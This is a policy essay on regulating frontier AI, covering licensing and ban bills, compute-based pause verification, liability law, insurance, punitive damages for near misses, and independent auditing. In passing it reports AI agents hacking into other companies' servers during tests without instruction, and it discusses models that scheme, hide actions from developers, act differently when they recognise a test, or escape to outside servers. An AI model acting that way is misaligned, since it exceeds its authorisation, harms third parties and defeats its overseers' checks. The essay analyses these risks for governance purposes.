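A government can require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. It can also temporarily pause all work above a certain level, or permanently ban a kind of system. These rules differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models.

| Rule | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
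| Permission before training | The developer must show that its plans and security are adequate for a model that does not exist yet | Training does not start |
| Permission before release | Either the developer must show that the finished model is safe enough, or the regulator must show that it is not | No release in the first case, release in the second |
| Temporary pause | Nobody has to prove anything about a particular model, but the government must meet the condition for ending the pause | The pause continues |
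| Permanent ban | A prosecutor must prove that the system fits the banned description | The defendant goes free |

A ban is stricter than licensing on paper, but it is harder to enforce. To send an engineer to prison, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model was a superintelligence, whereas a licensing office only has to turn down an application. A ban on something so hard to define probably needs a licensing system to work.

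### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that September. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would test for loss of control, for "scheming" (deceiving the people who design or operate the system), and for the risk that an adversary could turn the model into a weapon.

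The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, so a developer could receive a report that its model was dangerous and legally release it the next day. The sponsors say the purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The Secretary would also have to prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no progress since the bill went to committee the day it was introduced, though a broader framework from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes the same programme.

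An older U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have let officials refuse to allow an AI system's release. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. A developer would run the office's evaluation and submit the results. If the office opened a review, it would have 90 days to finish and five more to announce the result. It could prohibit release if it found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide, so a final answer could take about six months.

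Under S. 5616, the office can prohibit a model only after determining that its risks are insufficiently mitigated, so it cannot block a model when it is unsure. The bill also forbids the office to require tests for anything other than weapons and cyber risks. A model that hid its actions from its developer could therefore pass, unless that behaviour also created one of those risks. Congress has seen another bill that does test for loss of control, but it includes no power to refuse a model.

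The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September, combines all four rules. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two Senate bills, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

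Individuals who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also say the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

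The condition for ending the pause is badly chosen because a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it early by declaring a minimal staff complete. S. 5616 at least set deadlines, with 180 days to open its office and a year to write the rules. A fixed end date, which Congress could vote to extend, would be harder to manipulate.

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. According to Roll Call, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

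### Limits on AI that builds AI

The Sanders-Casar bill also bans systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

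Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails were in place, and punish company employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards. The law firm Crowell & Moring relied only on news reports when it described the plan on 18 November in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so the exact wording of the limit is unknown.

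The wording of a law on self-improvement will matter a good deal, because AI already does part of the work of improving AI. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If a law banned only self-improvement "without human input", a company could pay one engineer to approve every change without properly reviewing it. A better rule might require people to properly review any change an agent makes to the tests the next model must pass. That would slow the work down where an unnoticed error could do the most damage.

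### The case for asking first

The argument for prior approval has three premises: some harms from AI are irreversible, punishment afterwards cannot repair them, and tests can identify the dangerous systems in advance.

Whether a release can be undone depends on how the model is made available. Nobody can recall published weights, and a model that copied itself to servers outside anyone's control might be just as hard to recover. But Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, and nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of control outside a test. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger argument for licensing the publication of weights than for licensing a hosted chatbot.

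Dissolving a company can't undo the deaths its model has caused, but the threat of prison can make people careful beforehand if they know they are taking a serious risk. The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue in June apparently didn't know they were taking such a risk, so a harsher penalty might not have changed their decision.

The premise about tests is the weakest. Suppose 20 new frontier models apply for licences each year, and one of them is dangerous. The regulator's test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time. In an average year, it stops 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, and the share of dangerous models among those released falls from 5% to about 1.2%. That is a large improvement, but over ten years two dangerous models would still get licences on average, and just one could cause irreversible harm.

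Nobody knows the real figures, and 80% may be too high. A model that broke into real organisations as rarely as Anthropic's did would complete 10,000 test runs without a break-in about two times out of three. More runs would help find rare failures, but not those of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, or those that arise only when a customer later connects the model to tools the examiners never tried.

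Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as OpenAI's hacking evaluation did at Hugging Face. A law that required permission only before release would have encouraged more such evaluations without controlling how OpenAI ran them. Any licensing law therefore needs safety rules for testing, such as live monitoring and closed network connections.

Examiners can measure what a model is able to do more reliably than what it will do. S. 5616 would have compared a model's outputs with what a person could achieve without it. If 5 of 100 biology students could plan a dangerous experiment unaided, and 30 of 100 could with the model's help, that would be good evidence of danger. If the model made no difference, the result would be less informative, because the model might have held back or the students might have used it badly.

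Tests can thus justify a refusal but can't establish that a model is safe, so legislators have to decide when the remaining doubt should count against the developer. It should if the developer wants to publish the weights, because nobody could reverse a mistaken release. If the developer wants to offer a hosted model to a few hundred customers, with activity records and a working off switch, officials could reasonably allow the release unless they have found a specific danger.

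Some drafters have tried not to rely on tests alone. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, describes model legislation from 2024 that combined permits with hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers. A regulator could then still act after granting a permit by mistake.

### Vague definitions, small companies and sick patients

Critics of the proposed ban can point out that its central definition changed within three weeks. On 3 September the sponsors wanted to ban AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. By 23 September the AI had to exceed people across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new version is narrower, but it is still unclear which people the AI is compared with and how domains are counted. A model might beat the average adult at 90 of 100 tasks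 and the best expert at only 20. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and people still disagree about whether it has reached general intelligence, a lower threshold than the bill's.

The list of precursors is even less precise. Most chatbots can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, and if that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the bill would ban products already on sale. The Risk Evaluation Act defines superintelligence more tightly. A system qualifies only if it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could circumvent control.

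Supporters can reply that agencies routinely turn broad statutory terms into exact tests, and that the threshold of 10^25 operations is already specific. That is a fair answer for a licensing scheme, since a company can ask the department what the terms mean before it builds anything, but a poor one for a crime with a 20-year sentence. Congress should postpone the criminal penalties until the department has published its tests.

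A licence could also protect the leading companies from competition. If an application costs $20 million in tests and legal fees, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, and 40% for one that brings in $50 million. S. 5616 states that new requirements should not bar new entrants. The computing thresholds solve much of this problem, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can probably afford the application. They don't help with the pause, during which a newcomer could not train its first large model, while the leaders could presumably keep selling their existing models.

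Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring "medical breakthroughs". A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduce*, asked what would happen to specialised research systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The pause would probably not affect AlphaFold, since its developers trained it with far fewer than 10^25 operations, but it would affect the next general-purpose model, which might help researchers read papers and design experiments. A 90-day review would delay few treatments, because medicines take years to reach patients anyway. A pause of several years could harm patients much more, though nobody could say how much.

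### Drugs and reactors

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application and may generally begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe and provide substantial evidence that it works. If the trials are inconclusive, the company can't sell it. AI law could work similarly, letting developers start training a month after they apply unless officials object, but requiring approval before they publish a model's weights.

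The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A drug company can start by testing on a few dozen volunteers, and a bad reaction mostly harms the people who took the drug, whereas an escaped AI agent can harm people who never used it. A drug on sale also has the same active ingredient as the one in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools a week after approval. Finally, drugs and medical devices have stated uses, which frontier models lack.

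Nuclear licensing looks more like permission before training. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. Regulators can assess a reactor before it is built because engineers can calculate fairly well from its design how it will behave, but nobody can do that for an untrained model. An official reviewing a training plan could check the company's security, monitoring and rules for stopping, but would have to guess what the finished model could do. Models are also much easier to move than reactors, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send them abroad in an afternoon.

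A reader commenting on *RTFB* objects to both comparisons. The reader says that Russia invented drugs without an FDA, that France built a very good nuclear industry without America's regulator, and that scientists can move dangerous virus research to a country that allows it. The French example is weak, because France's own regulator licenses its reactors. The virus example is much better, because an escaped virus could cross borders wherever the laboratory was.

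### Why one country can't do it alone

Suppose two countries each have a 10% chance of building an uncontrollable AI over the next decade, and that such an AI would harm both of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one country builds it is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Suppose two countries each have an independent 10% chance of building an AI that escapes human control and harms both countries. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19%. An effective ban in one country would reduce this to 10%. If researchers and investors then moved to the other country and raised its chance to 15%, the ban would still help, but less. If they raised it to 20%, the ban would have made both countries slightly less safe. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of a national ban depends on what it causes other countries to do.

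Even without a treaty, a national rule is useful against smaller dangers. Better rules in California could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whatever China was doing. The argument for waiting for a treaty is strongest when the proposal is a long general pause. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

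The heads of two leading AI laboratories have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Such offers are easy to make while nobody meets the condition, but governments could test them by negotiating.

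Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do something similar with China. His bill would make agreements against superintelligence an aim of American policy, backed by export controls. Khanna has asked for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which seems more attainable than a ban because neither country would have to give up the technology.

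The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but the talks don't limit what either country may train. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Later that week, after he met Xi Jinping in Washington, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. Regular talks could help each government recognise when an incident caused by the other was an accident.

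The heads of AI companies also urged the United Nations to act that week, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge* (Barrett, 2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly had agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, but neither can inspect a data centre or bind a government. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must assess whether particular uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The convention lets each government decide, excludes national defence and sets no limit on training.

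### Checking a pause by counting chips

Inspectors can't see an algorithm from outside, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity. Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity. The number of operations that n chips perform in t seconds is then

C = n × 0.4 × 10^15 × t

A company would need about 9,600 chips to perform 10^25 operations in 30 days. With 1,000 chips, it would need more than nine months. If inspectors knew the location of every group of 1,000 or more chips, a company trying to cheat would have to train very slowly or spread the work over many small sites.

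S. 5616 contains some of the measures needed for this. It would require sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, record where they will use the product, and report suspicious deals. An American customer could avoid those checks. The bill also has a reporting procedure for data centres that can perform 10^20 operations a second, the equivalent of 100,000 of the chips in the example. At 40% of capacity, a data centre that size would take about 29 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and less than three days to reach the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25. A data centre a tenth as large could reach the Sanders-Casar threshold within a month, but would not have to report. A pause at 10^25 would therefore need a much lower reporting threshold.

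Sanders proposed stricter controls in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. According to congress.wiki, the Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data centre, with powers to inspect and to subpoena records, and the United States would restrict hardware exports to countries without comparable laws. Satellites can easily spot a building site, but a halt to construction would not stop a company from training a larger model in its existing data centres.

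Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were being used for, because the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. They could compare a company's records with its electricity use, or rerun a small part of the declared training to see whether they get the recorded result. Either country might refuse this access for fear of exposing trade secrets or military work. Equipment that confirmed the amount of training without revealing the model would make agreement easier, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

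Chip counts would also miss some routes to a dangerous model. A company could train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or give an existing model better tools. Algorithms improve too. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 6 × 10^23 in four years, far below the limit. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on each new one.

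## Can lawsuits and insurance restrain AI developers?

A court hearing a claim for damages only has to decide whether a particular company should pay for harm that has already happened, whereas a government that licenses or bans AI has to decide in advance which systems are too dangerous. The prospect of paying may also make companies more careful. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Senator Josh Hawley predicted at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that developers would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did.

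### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

The most common claim is for negligence, or carelessness. As Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explains, a claimant must generally prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of a reasonable precaution as an inequality, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

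B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

In a product liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. Every copy of a program is the same, so she must usually challenge its design or its warnings. In many American states, she must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which makes the claim much like a negligence claim.

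Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If a contractor's blasting breaks the neighbours' windows, the neighbours only have to prove that blasting is abnormally dangerous and that it caused the damage. (Lawyers also call some product claims strict, because the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless.) No American court is known to have classed the training or testing of AI as abnormally dangerous.

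### A patient harmed by wrong advice

Suppose a program classifies a brain scan as showing no bleeding. The radiologist agrees, and the patient suffers brain damage from a bleed that both missed.

The patient would probably sue the radiologist for negligence. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. The patient would have to show that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. If such programs become standard, a patient could also sue a doctor who ignored a correct warning. Doctors may then defer to the software because that is easier to defend in court. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and some scholars think it should also have a duty of safe care that it can't delegate to a machine.

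A product claim against the software company is harder. One missed bleed does not prove a defect, since every such program misses some. Iong adds that if the program kept learning after the sale, its developer can argue that the fault arose later. In the United States, FDA premarket approval blocks many claims about a device's design. Most AI devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, which usually doesn't block such claims, so their makers can still be sued.

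Strict liability would spare the patient these arguments, but American courts do not treat reading scans as abnormally dangerous. The European Parliament proposed strict liability for high-risk AI in 2020. *Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation* (De Micco, Grassi and colleagues, 2024) describes the proposal, under which operators would have had to carry insurance and pay up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. Lifelong care for a young patient could cost more than €2 million.

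Under all three theories, the patient has to prove causation. Suppose the radiologists in a group of hospitals would miss 50 bleeds a year without the program, but miss 80 with it because of a bad update. The program has harmed 30 patients. If nothing in the records sets those 30 apart, the chance that it harmed any one of the 80 is 30/80, or 37.5%. American courts ordinarily require more than 50%, so all 80 could lose. A record of what each radiologist thought before seeing the program's answer would help a great deal, because it would show which patients' radiologists changed their minds.

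### An agent breaks into a stranger's computers

Suppose an agent breaks into another company's servers during testing without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. A negligence claim would depend largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the break-in. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as such incidents become more frequent. OpenAI had its own warnings in May and June, which would weaken its defense in court.

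The victim might have more trouble proving an injury that the law recognises. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A company that spent $1 million investigating a break-in could therefore lose its case even if the developer was plainly careless.

Product liability is a poor fit because it normally applies only to defendants who sold or distributed the product, and most of the agents in the OpenAI case ran on an unreleased research model. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would suit the victim best, but a court would have to accept that testing hacking agents qualifies. An activity usually qualifies only if it remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Evidence that closing a network connection would easily have prevented the break-in would therefore strengthen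 a negligence claim but weaken a strict liability claim.

The victim could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Act allows private claims for losses of at least $5,000 but generally requires intentional access. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a provision mentioning recklessness could apply to a company that disables safeguards while leaving a network connection open. However, that provision still requires intentional access, and only the damage may be reckless. The Act also rules out private claims for negligently designed software. On 5 August 2026, a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed private customer accounts. Those agents were working for human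 users, so the ruling does little to settle cases where nobody directed the agent.

Finally, the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Even then, companies may blame one another. Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a test, and attributes this to a mistake by Irregular, a testing firm that Anthropic had also used. Knowing whom to sue is even harder when the model involved is a modified open-weight model.

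Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI. But a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued the company under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### Could the agent itself be liable?

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, as it does with companies, so that victims could sue the system directly. The European Parliament suggested such "electronic persons" in 2017. The system would need money to pay damages, presumably from insurance or a fund. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) find in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI as an object, without rights or duties, everywhere it has ruled on the matter.

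Critics fear that developers would use the agent to avoid liability. A developer could keep the profits and leave the agent with $1 million to meet a $500 million claim, much as a dishonest business uses a shell company. According to De Micco and colleagues, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called the idea an unacceptable moral hazard because a manufacturer that can shift liability to its robot has less reason to make it safe. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, telling a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

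LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* makes a more limited proposal that could help victims. An employer is liable for an employee only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent without legal duties can't commit one. If agents had duties, courts could hold the companies behind them liable in the same way. This is reasonable, but a legislature could get the same result more simply by making the company directly liable.

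### New rules in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the maker must then disprove it. The maker also stays liable for defects caused by updates under its control, so it can't easily blame what the program learned after the sale.

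A hacked company cannot get compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped both businesses and individuals prove fault and causation, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In Europe, a company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely mostly on each country's ordinary negligence law.

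### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with agents that hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This would remove the problem of intent in a case like OpenAI's, since a company testing an agent's hacking skills clearly knows about them. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage. Applying that word to the operator, as Hawley did in a newspaper article about his plans, would be better because a court can examine what a person knew but will struggle to decide whether software was reckless.

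Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties need the help because they have no contract with the developer and no chance to refuse the risk. In November, Crowell & Moring listed both proposals among those the new Congress might take up.

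Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's September 2025 AI LEAD Act is broader and would cover the patient too. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a business using the AI could often leave the case if the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction. Foreign developers would have to appoint a U.S. agent to accept lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Such terms matter to hospitals because one of the largest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright.

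A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 goes further. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes its use of joint and several liability. If the developer and the deployer had both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the whole sum from either one, and would not have to wait while the two companies argued over their shares.

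Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed roughly the opposite in 2025. According to the business news site PYMNTS, her bill would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals such as physicians use their products, provided they publish a description of the model and its main design specifications. A radiologist would know more about the tool's limits, but she would also bear the cost of faults she cannot correct.

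Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act would weaken America's lead in AI by making companies spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping" their tools. Some of that spending would be wasted, particularly if developers only added more warnings. But if a company doesn't pay for the damage its product causes, the victims do, and they have no control over how the company trains its models.

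### What courts can do without a new statute

Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November 2026, but courts can already apply older law to AI. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who took his own life after forming an intimate "relationship" with a chatbot. A federal court in California has let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Neither ruling established that a company was liable, and the parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered the evidence.

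The standard of reasonable care also changes with the technology. Under California's SB 53, the state can do little about a company whose safety framework makes few commitments, but a court hearing a negligence claim can compare that company with its competitors. If most developers stop a hacking test within an hour of an alert, one that lets the test run for a week will have to explain why, whatever its framework says. Claimants can also demand internal documents and question staff under oath, so they might learn far more than the state does from a short incident report.

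Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. Florida is seeking an injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If the judge granted it, Florida would have something close to a licensing system without passing a law to create one. It is debatable whether a single judge should have that much influence over a technology, and judges in other states might well order something different.

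### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. If p is the yearly probability of a disaster, H the harm it would do and W the company's wealth, the company's expected payment is

p × min(H, W)

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. Better security would halve the risk at a cost of $100 million a year. Since the security would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, the developer is careless under Hand's inequality if it doesn't buy it. But the security would reduce the developer's own expected payments by only $5 million a year.

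| Most the company could have to pay | Expected payment per year | Yearly saving from better security |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $16 billion | $16 million | $8 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |

The threat of a lawsuit justifies spending the $100 million on security only if the company stands to lose at least $200 billion. Real managers also care about their reputations and their lives, so they may buy the security anyway. But the example suggests that liability works much better against a faulty radiology program than against an AI that could cause a national disaster.

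In the worst cases, there might be no working court to award damages. Even after smaller disasters, courts are slow. If a case takes three years and the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow 512-fold before the judgment. The victims may still get their money, but the developer will have released many newer models without knowing whether its precautions were adequate.

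### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance worth more than their assets. The insurer would then have its own reasons to check their security, and could charge developers less if they used live monitoring or refuse to cover hacking tests connected to the internet.

Keith reports that one proposal at a congressional panel in October 2026 drew on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Each nuclear operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common fund, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps liability at about that level. With $16 billion of cover, the better security would still be worth only $8 million a year to the developer in the example.

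There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear reactors to share the cost, though this might encourage developers to watch one another more closely. Insurers have almost no history of AI disasters to base prices on, and some have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A $1 trillion loss would probably bankrupt the insurers too. Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for accidents that are large but that insurers can cover, such as an AI agent shutting down a chain of hospitals for a week. It would also guarantee that victims of such accidents could collect compensation when the company responsible is small.

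### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make developers pay for disasters too large to compensate. If an AI caused minor harm in a way that could easily have become catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay before an actual catastrophe, which might bankrupt it or leave no court able to enforce the award.

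Suppose the same developer's agents escape about once a year, and one escape in 1,000 leads to the $1 trillion disaster, while each of the others does $1 million of damage. To cover the disaster in advance, a court would add about $1 billion to the damages for each minor escape, which a company worth $10 billion can pay. The developer would expect to pay about $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm, and security that halved the number of escapes would save it about $500 million a year. In theory, this solves the problem of limited wealth.

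The size of the award depends on an estimate that one escape in 1,000 ends in disaster. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the right award would be $10 million, a hundred times smaller, and neither a jury nor the experts advising it could reliably tell today which figure is right. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, which would usually keep the award for $1 million of damage below $10 million. The Court has also allowed judges to consider the harm that might have happened, which leaves some room for Weil's idea, but an award of 1,000 times the compensation would be very hard to defend.

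The proposal also works only if a victim sues, and Delangue doesn't intend to. A government fine for near misses would avoid that problem but require a new statute. Either way, companies would have a strong reason to conceal their near misses. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and a company facing a $1 billion award for each such discovery might decide not to search. Courts or legislators would have to reduce the award substantially for prompt disclosure and penalize concealment more heavily than the near miss itself.

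## Who checks the auditors, the agencies and the executive?

A developer that could owe a large sum for a near miss has a reason not to look for one, so legislators increasingly want outsiders to look instead. These outsiders would mostly be private firms. Under Illinois's audit duty, for example, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects this to make auditors lower their standards as they compete to give their customers the least trouble.

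### An auditor that needs its client

The Enron case is a well-known precedent from accounting. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and another $27 million for other work for it. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client but decided to keep it. According to a record of the meeting, fees could one day reach $100 million a year. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated several years' profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt.

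Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, gave independent directors the choice of auditor, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay their own auditors.

One scandal can't show how much the fee mattered, but economists including Esther Duflo tested this more directly in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Judging a frontier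 model is also much harder than measuring smoke, so auditors of these models probably have more room to be lenient.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the government license the auditors. A developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including those for models it uses only internally.

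A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would submit a plan covering its test methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding the whole plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

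The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill also requires a simpler annual audit for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and it forbids making the auditor's pay depend on the result. It has no such ban for verifiers and leaves the matter to the Under Secretary's rules. Congress should extend the ban to verifiers in the bill itself.

The access rules are stronger. A verifier could ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe in its report any material limit on its work. OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to look at only one week, whereas a verifier could have asked to look at the months before it as well.

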